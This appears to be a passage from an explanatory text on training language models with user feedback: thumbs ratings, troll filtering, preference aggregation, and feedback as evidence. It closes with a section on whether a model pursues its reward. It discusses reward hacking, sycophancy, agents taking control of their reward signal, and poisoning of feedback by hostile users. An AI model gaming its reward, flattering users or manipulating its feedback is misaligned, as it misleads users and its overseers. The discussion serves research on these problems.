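Cursor's team has doubts about using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In a discussion summarised by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, team members referred to OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy and noted that such ratings overrepresent the people who bother to click. They preferred to track whether users accept edits, keep the code, switch to another model or stop using Cursor. Nearly all users supply some of these signals just by using the product.

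Cursor still collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cursor's Lee Robinson explained how the company uses them in a mid-2026 conference talk, published as *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). It uses the ratings and accompanying comments to classify Composer's weaknesses, then builds tests and harder training tasks around those weaknesses. One group of tests covers when an agent should ask or object and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision, which is the judgement that the evasive questions had distorted. Robinson describes the ratings as a way to find faults, which is close to the use that critics of OpenAI's thumbs reward might accept.

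## BlenderBot 3: users who mislead and users who disagree

Programmers who use Cursor have work to finish, so few of them have a reason to mislead the model. A free public chatbot also attracts people who want to see it misbehave. Meta opened one, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022 to study how a model could learn from its users. Meta later published conversations and ratings that users had agreed to share, so outsiders can see how reliable the feedback was.

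### What the crowd sent

Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message, and after a thumbs-down the site asked for a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it live, which left time to clean the data first. The risk had a precedent in Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users deliberately taught to behave badly in 2016.

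Within days of its release, BlenderBot 3 was making offensive remarks. Fortune (2022) reported that Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the remarks painful to see but defended public tests as necessary. In the first few days, users flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate but 1.36% as nonsensical, according to Meta AI (2022).

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months after launch. They classed about 30% of participants as hostile, meaning that these people sent abuse or tried to provoke the bot. The cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, since it depended on how many messages an automatic safety filter had flagged. The share also depended on publicity. Users had been much less hostile in a small advertising trial before the launch.

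People who bait a chatbot may still rate it honestly. To check, Xu and colleagues asked annotators to judge samples of the replies users had rated.

| User's reaction | Replies judged good, ordinary conversations | Replies judged good, hostile conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
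| Flagged as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Complaints carried much more information than praise. In ordinary conversations, a thumbs-up doubled the odds that annotators would call a reply good, while an "off topic" flag divided those odds by nearly nine. Praise from hostile users was less informative, but their complaints were still useful. Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to annotator error, because annotators had to guess what the user had asked for.

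### Trusting some users over others

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the two kinds of user helpers and trolls. Its best method splits the users' labels into parts and compares the labels in each part with the predictions of a model trained on the other parts. If a user disagrees with the predictions too often, the method discards everything from that user. It then discards any remaining label that contradicts the model's prediction.

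Judging each user by all their labels helps because it pools weak evidence. Suppose the checking model is right 90% of the time, helpers always label correctly, and trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. A helper then disagrees with the model on 10% of labels and a troll on 74%. If each user has given ten labels, discarding those who disagree with the model on six or more removes about 91% of the trolls and only one helper in several thousand.

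Ju and colleagues tested several filters on short messages that annotators had labelled as safe or unsafe. In most of the tests, simulated trolls made up half the users. Ordinary trolls mislabelled 80% of their messages. "Gaslight" trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and always marked them safe. The table shows how often the trained classifier was wrong.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
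| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing users entirely is too crude by itself, because even trolls label some messages correctly. The combined filter works well against ordinary trolls and makes results one percentage point worse when everyone is honest. It does more harm than good against gaslight trolls, probably because the checking model's training data contains no correctly labelled messages of the kind they send.

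On BlenderBot 3's real ratings, filtering out unreliable users helped much less, raising a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on annotators' labels reached 88.8% with a quarter as many labels, and adding the filtered user ratings brought this to 89.2%. The gain from filtering may have been small because users gave only about two reactions in each conversation that had any, too few to judge whether many of them were reliable. The comparison also favours annotators' labels, because annotators supplied the correct answers for the test. A reward model that had learned something users want and annotators overlook would have scored lower for it.

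Xu and colleagues then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, using a reward model fitted to both kinds of rating and to safety data. Annotators judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the old version. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

Trials on a smaller model suggest how much of this improvement the users' ratings alone could have produced. Training directly on the ratings brought no significant gain. Fitting a reward model to the ratings and using it to label every reply achieved nearly 90% of the full reward model's gain, but the full reward model was also the judge in that comparison. When replies were measured by their similarity to ones written by experts, the users' ratings achieved only about a quarter of the gain.

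### Newer threats and defences

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single hostile user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and ratings. They tested open models with 7 billion parameters, not a live product, so we don't know how well companies' own filters would block such an attack.

Better filtering usually requires a trusted standard. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that reward models memorise individual errors in noisy feedback, and it corrects the models with a small number of clean labels. In its examples, a model trained with the corrected reward refused harmful requests that models trained with other rewards answered. The company has to pay people it trusts for the clean labels, which will reflect those people's tastes.

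*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses a performance gap between two models to estimate the quality of unvetted users' ratings, and weights the ratings accordingly. If one of two answers comes from a much stronger model, a careful user should usually pick it, while someone clicking at random will pick it half the time. The method can therefore give too little weight to people with unusual tastes, because a user who honestly prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look careless.

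Ju and colleagues' filter has the same weakness, because it treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. That is reasonable when users are judging whether a message contains a threat, but when they are judging which of two decent answers is better, it could remove honest users who are in the minority.

### When honest users disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

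The reward model can't correct for this because its only inputs are the prompt and the answer. The user's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", which is anything that influences a rating but is not an input to the reward model.

| | Share of users | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second group | 40% | 0 | 1 |
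| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Answer A wins the vote 60 to 40, although the people who prefer A would lose only 0.1 in utility by getting B, while those who prefer B lose all of theirs by getting A. A Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's. If β is 0.1 and both answers were equally likely before training, the trained model gives A 98% of the time. Average utility is then 0.61, whereas always giving B would yield 0.94.

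Collecting more votes wouldn't help. If the second group valued A at 0.95 instead of 0, everyone would vote as before, but A's average would be 0.98 and A would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to determine which answer has the higher average utility.

Choices do reflect strength of preference if people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. Suppose everyone chose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the utilities in the table as scores. The first group would pick A 52% of the time and the second group 27%, so B would win overall, 58% to 42%. The more consistently people pick the option they prefer, the less their choices reflect how strongly they prefer it.

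With three or more answers, the learned reward follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the company includes. Suppose it adds an answer C, which is B with a typo, and compares every pair equally often. The first group prefers A to both others, the second prefers both others to A, and everyone prefers B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now has the highest reward. If C were instead A with a typo, A would average 80% and B 40%.

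Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people disagree about the answer, and a cautious company can train on the low end. They tested this on the HH-RLHF data, where annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring answers by the low end reduced this to 13%, but also reduced accuracy at judging helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

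### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The averages of 0.60 and 0.94 are meaningful only if a unit of utility is worth the same in both groups (the condition of a comparable scale). If we multiply the first group's numbers by ten, A's average becomes 6.0 and B's 5.8, which puts A ahead. Nobody in the group would choose differently after this change, and we can't determine from ratings which scale is right.

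A company could use other evidence. Missing a grant may cost a student thousands of dollars, while an unwanted paragraph takes another student ten seconds to read, and few people would doubt that the grant matters more. But that is a judgement about people's interests, and someone at the company has to make it.

Counting every vote equally is also a judgement, though there is a case for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a company gave extra weight to strong feelings, its users would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

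### Honest people who exaggerate

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have a reason to act strategically once they understand how a company combines their ratings. Even a rater who isn't a troll may do this because she wants an assistant that suits her.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rater who gains by lying, which we restate here in terms of style. One rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. The first answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and the second scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first rater also pretends to dislike warmth as much as the other likes it, their ratings for warmth cancel out and the second answer wins. The first rater's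 utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everyone. They also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total utility, or 1% for a hundred raters. The proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can produce terrible results for nearly everyone.

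Their own method gives only approximate protection. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters give warmth weights of −1, 0.5 and 1, the median is 0.5, and it stays there if the last rater claims a weight of 100, while the average rises from 0.17 to 33.

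The guarantee depends on three strong assumptions: each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known qualities, the model can produce any mixture of those qualities, and each rater's examples cover a wide range of behaviour. The second fails if, for example, a very warm answer can't also be very short. The method also needs many ratings from each person. One term in its error is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of ratings from each, so if the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many ratings to keep that term from growing. Companies that rely on user feedback usually have many users who each give few ratings.

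A median also ignores real differences in how strongly users prefer an option. In the example with two groups, the median user prefers A by 0.1, so a median rule chooses A. The rule prevents exaggerated losses from swaying the result, but it does so by ignoring the size of any loss, including the second group's real one.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the usual practice of pooling everyone's ratings. They treat each question as a choice between two answers and assume that users will ask the same mix of questions as the raters judged. A model fitted to the pooled choices then behaves as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied that person's choice. In the example, it would give A 60% of the time, for an average utility of 0.74. If raters always choose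 the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by exaggerating, because a vote doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

This protection doesn't cover a model trained to give whichever of three or more answers has the highest reward. When answer C made B the winner, the first group could have made A win again by claiming to prefer the copy with the typo to the clean one.

Rules that count only votes can still do very badly when a minority has much more at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that such a rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable total utility in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But they estimated how strongly people felt from how consistently they chose, so a rare but serious loss, such as a missed grant, might not show up in their results.

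They also propose maximising total utility without letting any person's utility fall below a set floor. On the chatbot answers, this protected annotators who fared worse under the other methods than they would have with random answers, but it lowered average utility somewhat. The company must know each person's utilities to set the floor, so people can again gain by exaggerating them.

Another approach is to pay people in a way that makes honesty their best choice. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes several such schemes for paid workers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real applications. Paying users would also remove one of the main attractions of user feedback, which is that it is free.

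### A separate reward for each person

For matters of taste, a company could avoid combining preferences by fitting a separate reward to each user. In the example, the first group would get A and the second B, and everyone would have a utility of 1. Each rating would affect only the user who gave it, so nobody would gain by exaggerating, and a troll would make only their own assistant worse.

The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. BlenderBot 3's users reacted to between 4% and 5% of its messages. At that rate, one person would have to read about 45,000 replies to supply 2,000 ratings.

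A company can reduce this number by learning a set of qualities from everyone's ratings and then estimating only how much each user cares about each quality. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each of 2,387 annotators by 15 such weights, though they don't claim that 15 would be enough in practice. Estimating fewer weights takes fewer ratings, but the weights can't represent a taste that the shared qualities leave out. Training a separate set of add-on model weights for each user would take more computation and storage, and no company could test a million different versions by hand before releasing them.

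Personal rewards also remove a safeguard against flattery, because when a company pools ratings, people who dislike flattery partly offset those who enjoy it. The profile behind each personal reward could help a model recognise susceptible users, as the notes did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The company would also have to store a detailed record of what each customer likes to hear.

Personal rewards also cannot settle questions that affect other people. If a user wants help writing a misleading advertisement, that user's personal reward does not reflect the preferences of the people who would read the advertisement. The company therefore still needs limits that apply to everyone, and it has to decide whose preferences those limits should reflect.

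## Cobot and chat logs: reading feedback as evidence

The filters on BlenderBot 3's ratings were a way to choose which users to believe. A more general approach is to treat every rating as evidence of what the user wants. How much a thumbs-up counts then depends on who gave it, what they expected and how freely they give praise. Researchers found they needed to interpret feedback this way as early as 2000, when a chat program called Cobot began learning from its users.

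### Cobot in LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world laid out as a mansion, where each room is a chat channel. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, an agent that spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. It was already popular there for answering questions and reporting who talked to whom. In May 2000 the researchers also let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, bringing up sports or politics, introducing two users to each other, or starting a "roll call", a local game in which people announce that they share a feeling.

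Anyone could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command. Cobot also counted gestures that users already exchanged, such as hugs and spankings, as weaker signals. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, although some users were reacting to something else it had said. It learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of the users in the room, so that a few enthusiasts couldn't dominate its behavior.

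Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave too little feedback to reveal a preference, and 218 of the 254 gave it 20 times or fewer. One user, "User M", gave 594 of the rewards and punishments, nearly a fifth of the total. M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time.

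Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. M and another dedicated trainer gave less and less feedback even though Cobot had learned what they liked. Isbell and colleagues attributed the decline to people growing bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and to satisfied users seeing no need to keep saying so. They concluded that average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was inadequate here and perhaps inappropriate. Similarly, a company that sees its rate of thumbs-up fall can't tell from that alone whether its users are annoyed or content.

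### Praise as a message

A trainer who stops praising a trick once the learner has mastered it seems to regard praise as a message that the learner has already understood. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people generally teach this way. Participants trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each step, they gave feedback using a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

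If feedback is a message, a teacher can praise every correct step. But this is risky if the dog simply wants as much praise as possible. Suppose the teacher gives +1 for each step towards the house, including the last, and −0.5 for each step back. A dog at the door gets 1 for going in, which ends the session. If it steps back and returns, it gets −0.5 and then 1, and is at the door again. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing this forever is worth

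(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.1.

That is more than 1, so a dog that maximises reward never enters the house, whereas a dog that takes praise to mean "that was the right step" goes straight in. The teacher could break the loop by rewarding only the arrival, or by increasing the penalty for a backward step to 1.

In the first experiment, 39 people each rated single steps by 24 different dogs. The ratings of 36 of them contained at least one such loop, even when judged by what they themselves said about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept. In a later experiment, participants watched one dog improve. After the dog had walked the path perfectly for seven days, they still praised the intermediate steps, but less than before. By then, the one loop that the researchers checked no longer brought a reliable gain.

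Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs controlled by real learning algorithms. Participants taught all the dogs to stay on the path, but they could teach the complete task only to dogs that treated feedback as a message. The reward maximisers collected praise along the path without entering the house, and participants did not praise them less in response. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house could train every kind of dog, so the reward maximisers were able to learn the task but needed a different kind of teaching from what people gave them.

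*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports a similar pattern, in which people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

The standard method of training language models avoids these loops because it scores each answer separately. They could return if a company trained a model on the sum of rewards over a conversation. If users thanked a coding assistant for every bug it fixed, the assistant would then get more reward by leaving a bug to fix in the next turn.

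### Praise that depends on the learner

People also adjust their feedback to what they expect of the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

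No reward defined on the step alone can fit these ratings, because the same step got praise from one group and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage, which is its value minus the value of what the learner usually does. Suppose three replies are worth 0, 6 and 10 to a trainer. A learner that always gives the worst reply gets +6 for trying the middle one. Once it always gives the best reply, the middle one gets 6 − 10 = −4, and the best gets 10 − 10 = 0. Praise for a behaviour therefore falls to zero as the learner masters it, which fits the silence of Cobot's most dedicated trainers.

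MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that interprets feedback as advantage. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can perform sub-optimally even with this kind of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

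If chatbot users rate answers against their expectations, old ratings stop being comparable to new ones as models improve. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a working ten-line program in 2023 may give the same program a thumbs-down now. A reward model fitted to both ratings would treat them as a disagreement about quality, when only the user's expectations had changed.

### Updating on a thumbs-up

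Reading feedback as evidence takes a prior, which is a set of probabilities for what the person might want, and a model of how she gives feedback. Bayes' rule then combines them:

P(she wants X, given her feedback) ∝ P(her feedback, if she wants X) × P(she wants X).

Suppose an assistant gives a short answer and considers it equally likely that the user prefers short answers or long ones. She is known to praise nearly everything. She gives a thumbs-up to 98% of the answers she likes and 94% of those she doesn't, and a thumbs-down to the rest. After a thumbs-up, the probability that she prefers short answers is

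0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.94) = 0.51.

The thumbs-up raised the estimate by one percentage point. A thumbs-down would have lowered it to 25%, and it would take about 26 thumbs-ups to offset that. A user who gives thumbs-ups more sparingly might give one to 30% of the answers she likes and 5% of those she doesn't. Her thumbs-up would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. Training that uses thumbs-ups directly as a reward would count the two users' clicks equally. Bayes' rule corrects for how readily each user gives a thumbs-up, but not for how much they care.

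Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the method to almost any behaviour by treating it as a choice from a set of options. If r(c) is the reward of what option c stands for, the person chooses c with probability

exp(k × r(c)) / sum of exp(k × r(option)) over all the options,

where k measures how reliably she chooses the better one. With two answers and k at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Other behaviour takes more interpretation. A person who switches off a robot could have left it alone, so she evidently prefers a stopped robot to whatever it was about to do. On their account, praise means that the robot did better than she expected and punishment that it did worse, which agrees with the experiment on good and bad dogs.

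Fitting a reward model to comparisons is therefore already a way of reading feedback as evidence. The standard recipe simplifies this by using the same rater model for everyone and by training the policy to maximise the best estimate of the reward as if that estimate were certain.

### Doubting the written reward

A designer's own reward function can also serve as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that must cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive into any lava in its path.

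Their alternative assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward, if the true reward is r) ∝ exp(k × average r of the behaviour it produces in training).

Suppose there are two candidates for what she really wants, one in which lava carries no penalty and one in which it carries a penalty of 100. With no lava in training, her written reward produces the same behaviour and is equally likely under both, so it gives no information about lava. If the robot began with even odds, it still has even odds, and crossing the lava has an expected penalty of 50. A detour with a penalty of 2 is clearly better, and would be even if the robot thought there was only a 3% chance that lava was harmful. In a simulated version of this world, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the inference with cautious planning, and the robot went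 around the lava.

A company's mixture of reward signals is a written reward in this sense. If engineers choose the weights by looking at recipes, emails and code, the mixture is evidence of what they want from an assistant in those cases. It is very weak evidence of what they would want for a user who is losing touch with reality, and an assistant that took this into account would be more cautious with that user.

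Assistance games make the person an active participant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In such a game, a thumbs-up is evidence about the reward, not the reward itself, so the assistant gains nothing by coaxing praise out of the user, provided that its model of the user accounts for the effect of flattery.

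These games are hard to solve because each player's best behaviour depends on the other's. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Her strategy depends in turn on what the robot already believes. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only in environments with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in one with about 10^400 possible goals, which is closer to the variety of things people ask for.

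When a robot serves several people, some may mislead it to get their own way. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a game in which people show what they want by choosing options for themselves before the robot acts for everyone. Anyone who lies must then take an option they like less, which reduces the temptation, whereas a user loses nothing by giving a false thumbs-up.

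### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a wrong model of the person can mislead as badly as a wrong reward. Suppose a company mistakes the user who praises nearly everything for the one who rarely gives praise. After she gives ten thumbs-ups to short answers, the company would put the odds that she prefers them at about 60 million to one, when the correct odds are about 1.5 to one.

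MacGlashan and colleagues saw this kind of error when they trained their robot with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a measurement of how good an action is. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward to tell it that this was right. Because one reward was less than the many it had received before, the algorithm lowered its estimate of how good staying still was, and the robot drove forward.

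Reading feedback as a message can fail too. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as that reading assumes. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. A learner that took this praise literally would conclude that moving away from the house was correct. Jeon and colleagues also warn that nobody observes the set of options a person had in mind, and that a wrong guess about it can make the inference worse.

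A company can't tell from clicks alone which answers a user likes. If she gives every answer a thumbs-up, she may like them all, or she may be polite about the ones she dislikes. To find out which, the company needs other evidence, such as whether she used the answer or asked again, or what she said in a survey.

Training directly on thumbs-ups faces the same objection, because it also relies on a model of the person. It assumes that her rating equals the value of the answer, the same assumption that made the robot drive forward. With an explicit model, a company can at least test its assumptions on people whose wishes it knows, and lower k when it is unsure how reliably users choose.

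### What users write next

A follow-up message can be much more specific than a click. For example, "Could you label the y-axis?" shows what was wrong and how to fix it. Cursor counts dissatisfied follow-ups from programmers, but the count leaves out their content.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in two public collections. WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are testing the models. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a demand for more detail.

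Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When the researchers read these requests, they found users praising the model for complying when it should have refused. The automatic labelling needed for larger samples was also poor. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and about 40% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

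To test whether the wording of complaints is useful, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version they gave it the complaint as well as the original request, and in another only the request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these answers. In a third version, they skipped the rewriting and used praised answers as good examples and criticised ones as bad. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

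| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Across both collections, showing the complaint improved the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. Most of the improvement over the starting models came from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. On WildBench, new answers to randomly chosen requests worked better than new answers to requests that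 had drawn complaints.

### Whether the judges can see the improvement

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that results like these understate the value of feedback because the model judging the answers is biased against it. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program or removing a crucial detail. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with or without simulated user feedback.

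The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained more than 30 percentage points. More specific feedback helped more:

| Simulated feedback | Gain, larger model | Gain, smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something is wrong | +3.4 points | +10.3 points |
| What is wrong | +6.3 points | +16.7 points |
| How to fix it | +9.3 points | +31.6 points |

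The first row corresponds roughly to the information in a thumbs-down, so in this test the wording of a full correction helped about three times as much as the bare complaint. Real users may do worse than the simulated ones, which had the exact location of the error.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repair was better. For the larger model's answers, it chose the repair written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one written with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. When only the repair written with feedback had succeeded, the judge picked it just 54.6% of the time for the larger model's answers, compared with 80.9% for the smaller model's. The difference is probably because the judge could still easily spot errors that the smaller model couldn't fix without feedback. A judge that can't find an error unaided may not notice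 when someone has fixed it, and then tends to choose the answer with the better style.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. In 1,000 cases, feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But an answer counted as repaired if it did what the user's message asked, and the models saw that message only when they were given feedback. The automatic check also agreed poorly with a human annotator on these cases, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

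The bias probably explains part of Liu and colleagues' results. Their reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it saw just the original request, but 48% when it also saw the complaint. Whether bias explains the drop on WildBench is less clear, because those were new requests that nobody had complained about. Mistral's score there was 20 points lower when its training answers had taken complaints into account. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, although they expect their findings to hold for training. Training a model on corrections from real users and then testing it on problems with checkable answers would help settle the matter, since no judge's taste would affect the score.

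Other researchers already train models on what users write next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) as examples. Any such method needs a way to tell whether feedback applies only to the user who wrote it or to everyone. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That message is strong evidence about what that user wants, and an assistant could use it to update its prior for her without changing the recipe it gives anyone else.

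## OpenAI's o3: whether a trained model pursues its reward

So far, reward has stood for what a person or a company wants. What a model trained on that reward pursues is a separate question. The Markov reward theorem guarantees that consistent preferences can be written as a reward, but not that a system trained on the reward acquires those preferences. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings might try to get thumbs-ups, or it might only have picked up a habit of agreeing. In 2026, researchers tested a version of this question on o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

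### Agents that value the signal

The thermostat that could warm its own thermometer is a simple case. If it can plan ahead, and heating the room takes ten steps while heating the thermometer takes one, it gets nine extra rewards by heating the thermometer.

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that an agent built to maximise expected reward has reward as its goal, whatever its designers hoped the reward would represent. Such an agent does the intended task only while that is the best way to get reward, and a capable one may find a better way, such as taking control of whatever issues the reward. Dewey instead proposed agents that use a utility function, which they may have to learn, to evaluate the futures they predict. For example, a thermostat designed this way to keep a room warm would have no reason to heat its thermometer instead, because it would predict that the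 room would stay cold.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving ideal agents a "delusion box" that lets them rewrite their observations before receiving them. They argued that a reward maximiser would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, but a knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it could learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a way to press its own thumbs-up button.

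### Habits that reward leaves behind

These arguments concern agents that maximise reward by definition. Engineers who train a language model instead start with a network that already behaves in some way and adjust it after each batch of rewards. In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik distinguished a system that optimises something from a system that a training process has optimised for something. The training process selects for reward, but the resulting model may have a different objective or none. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

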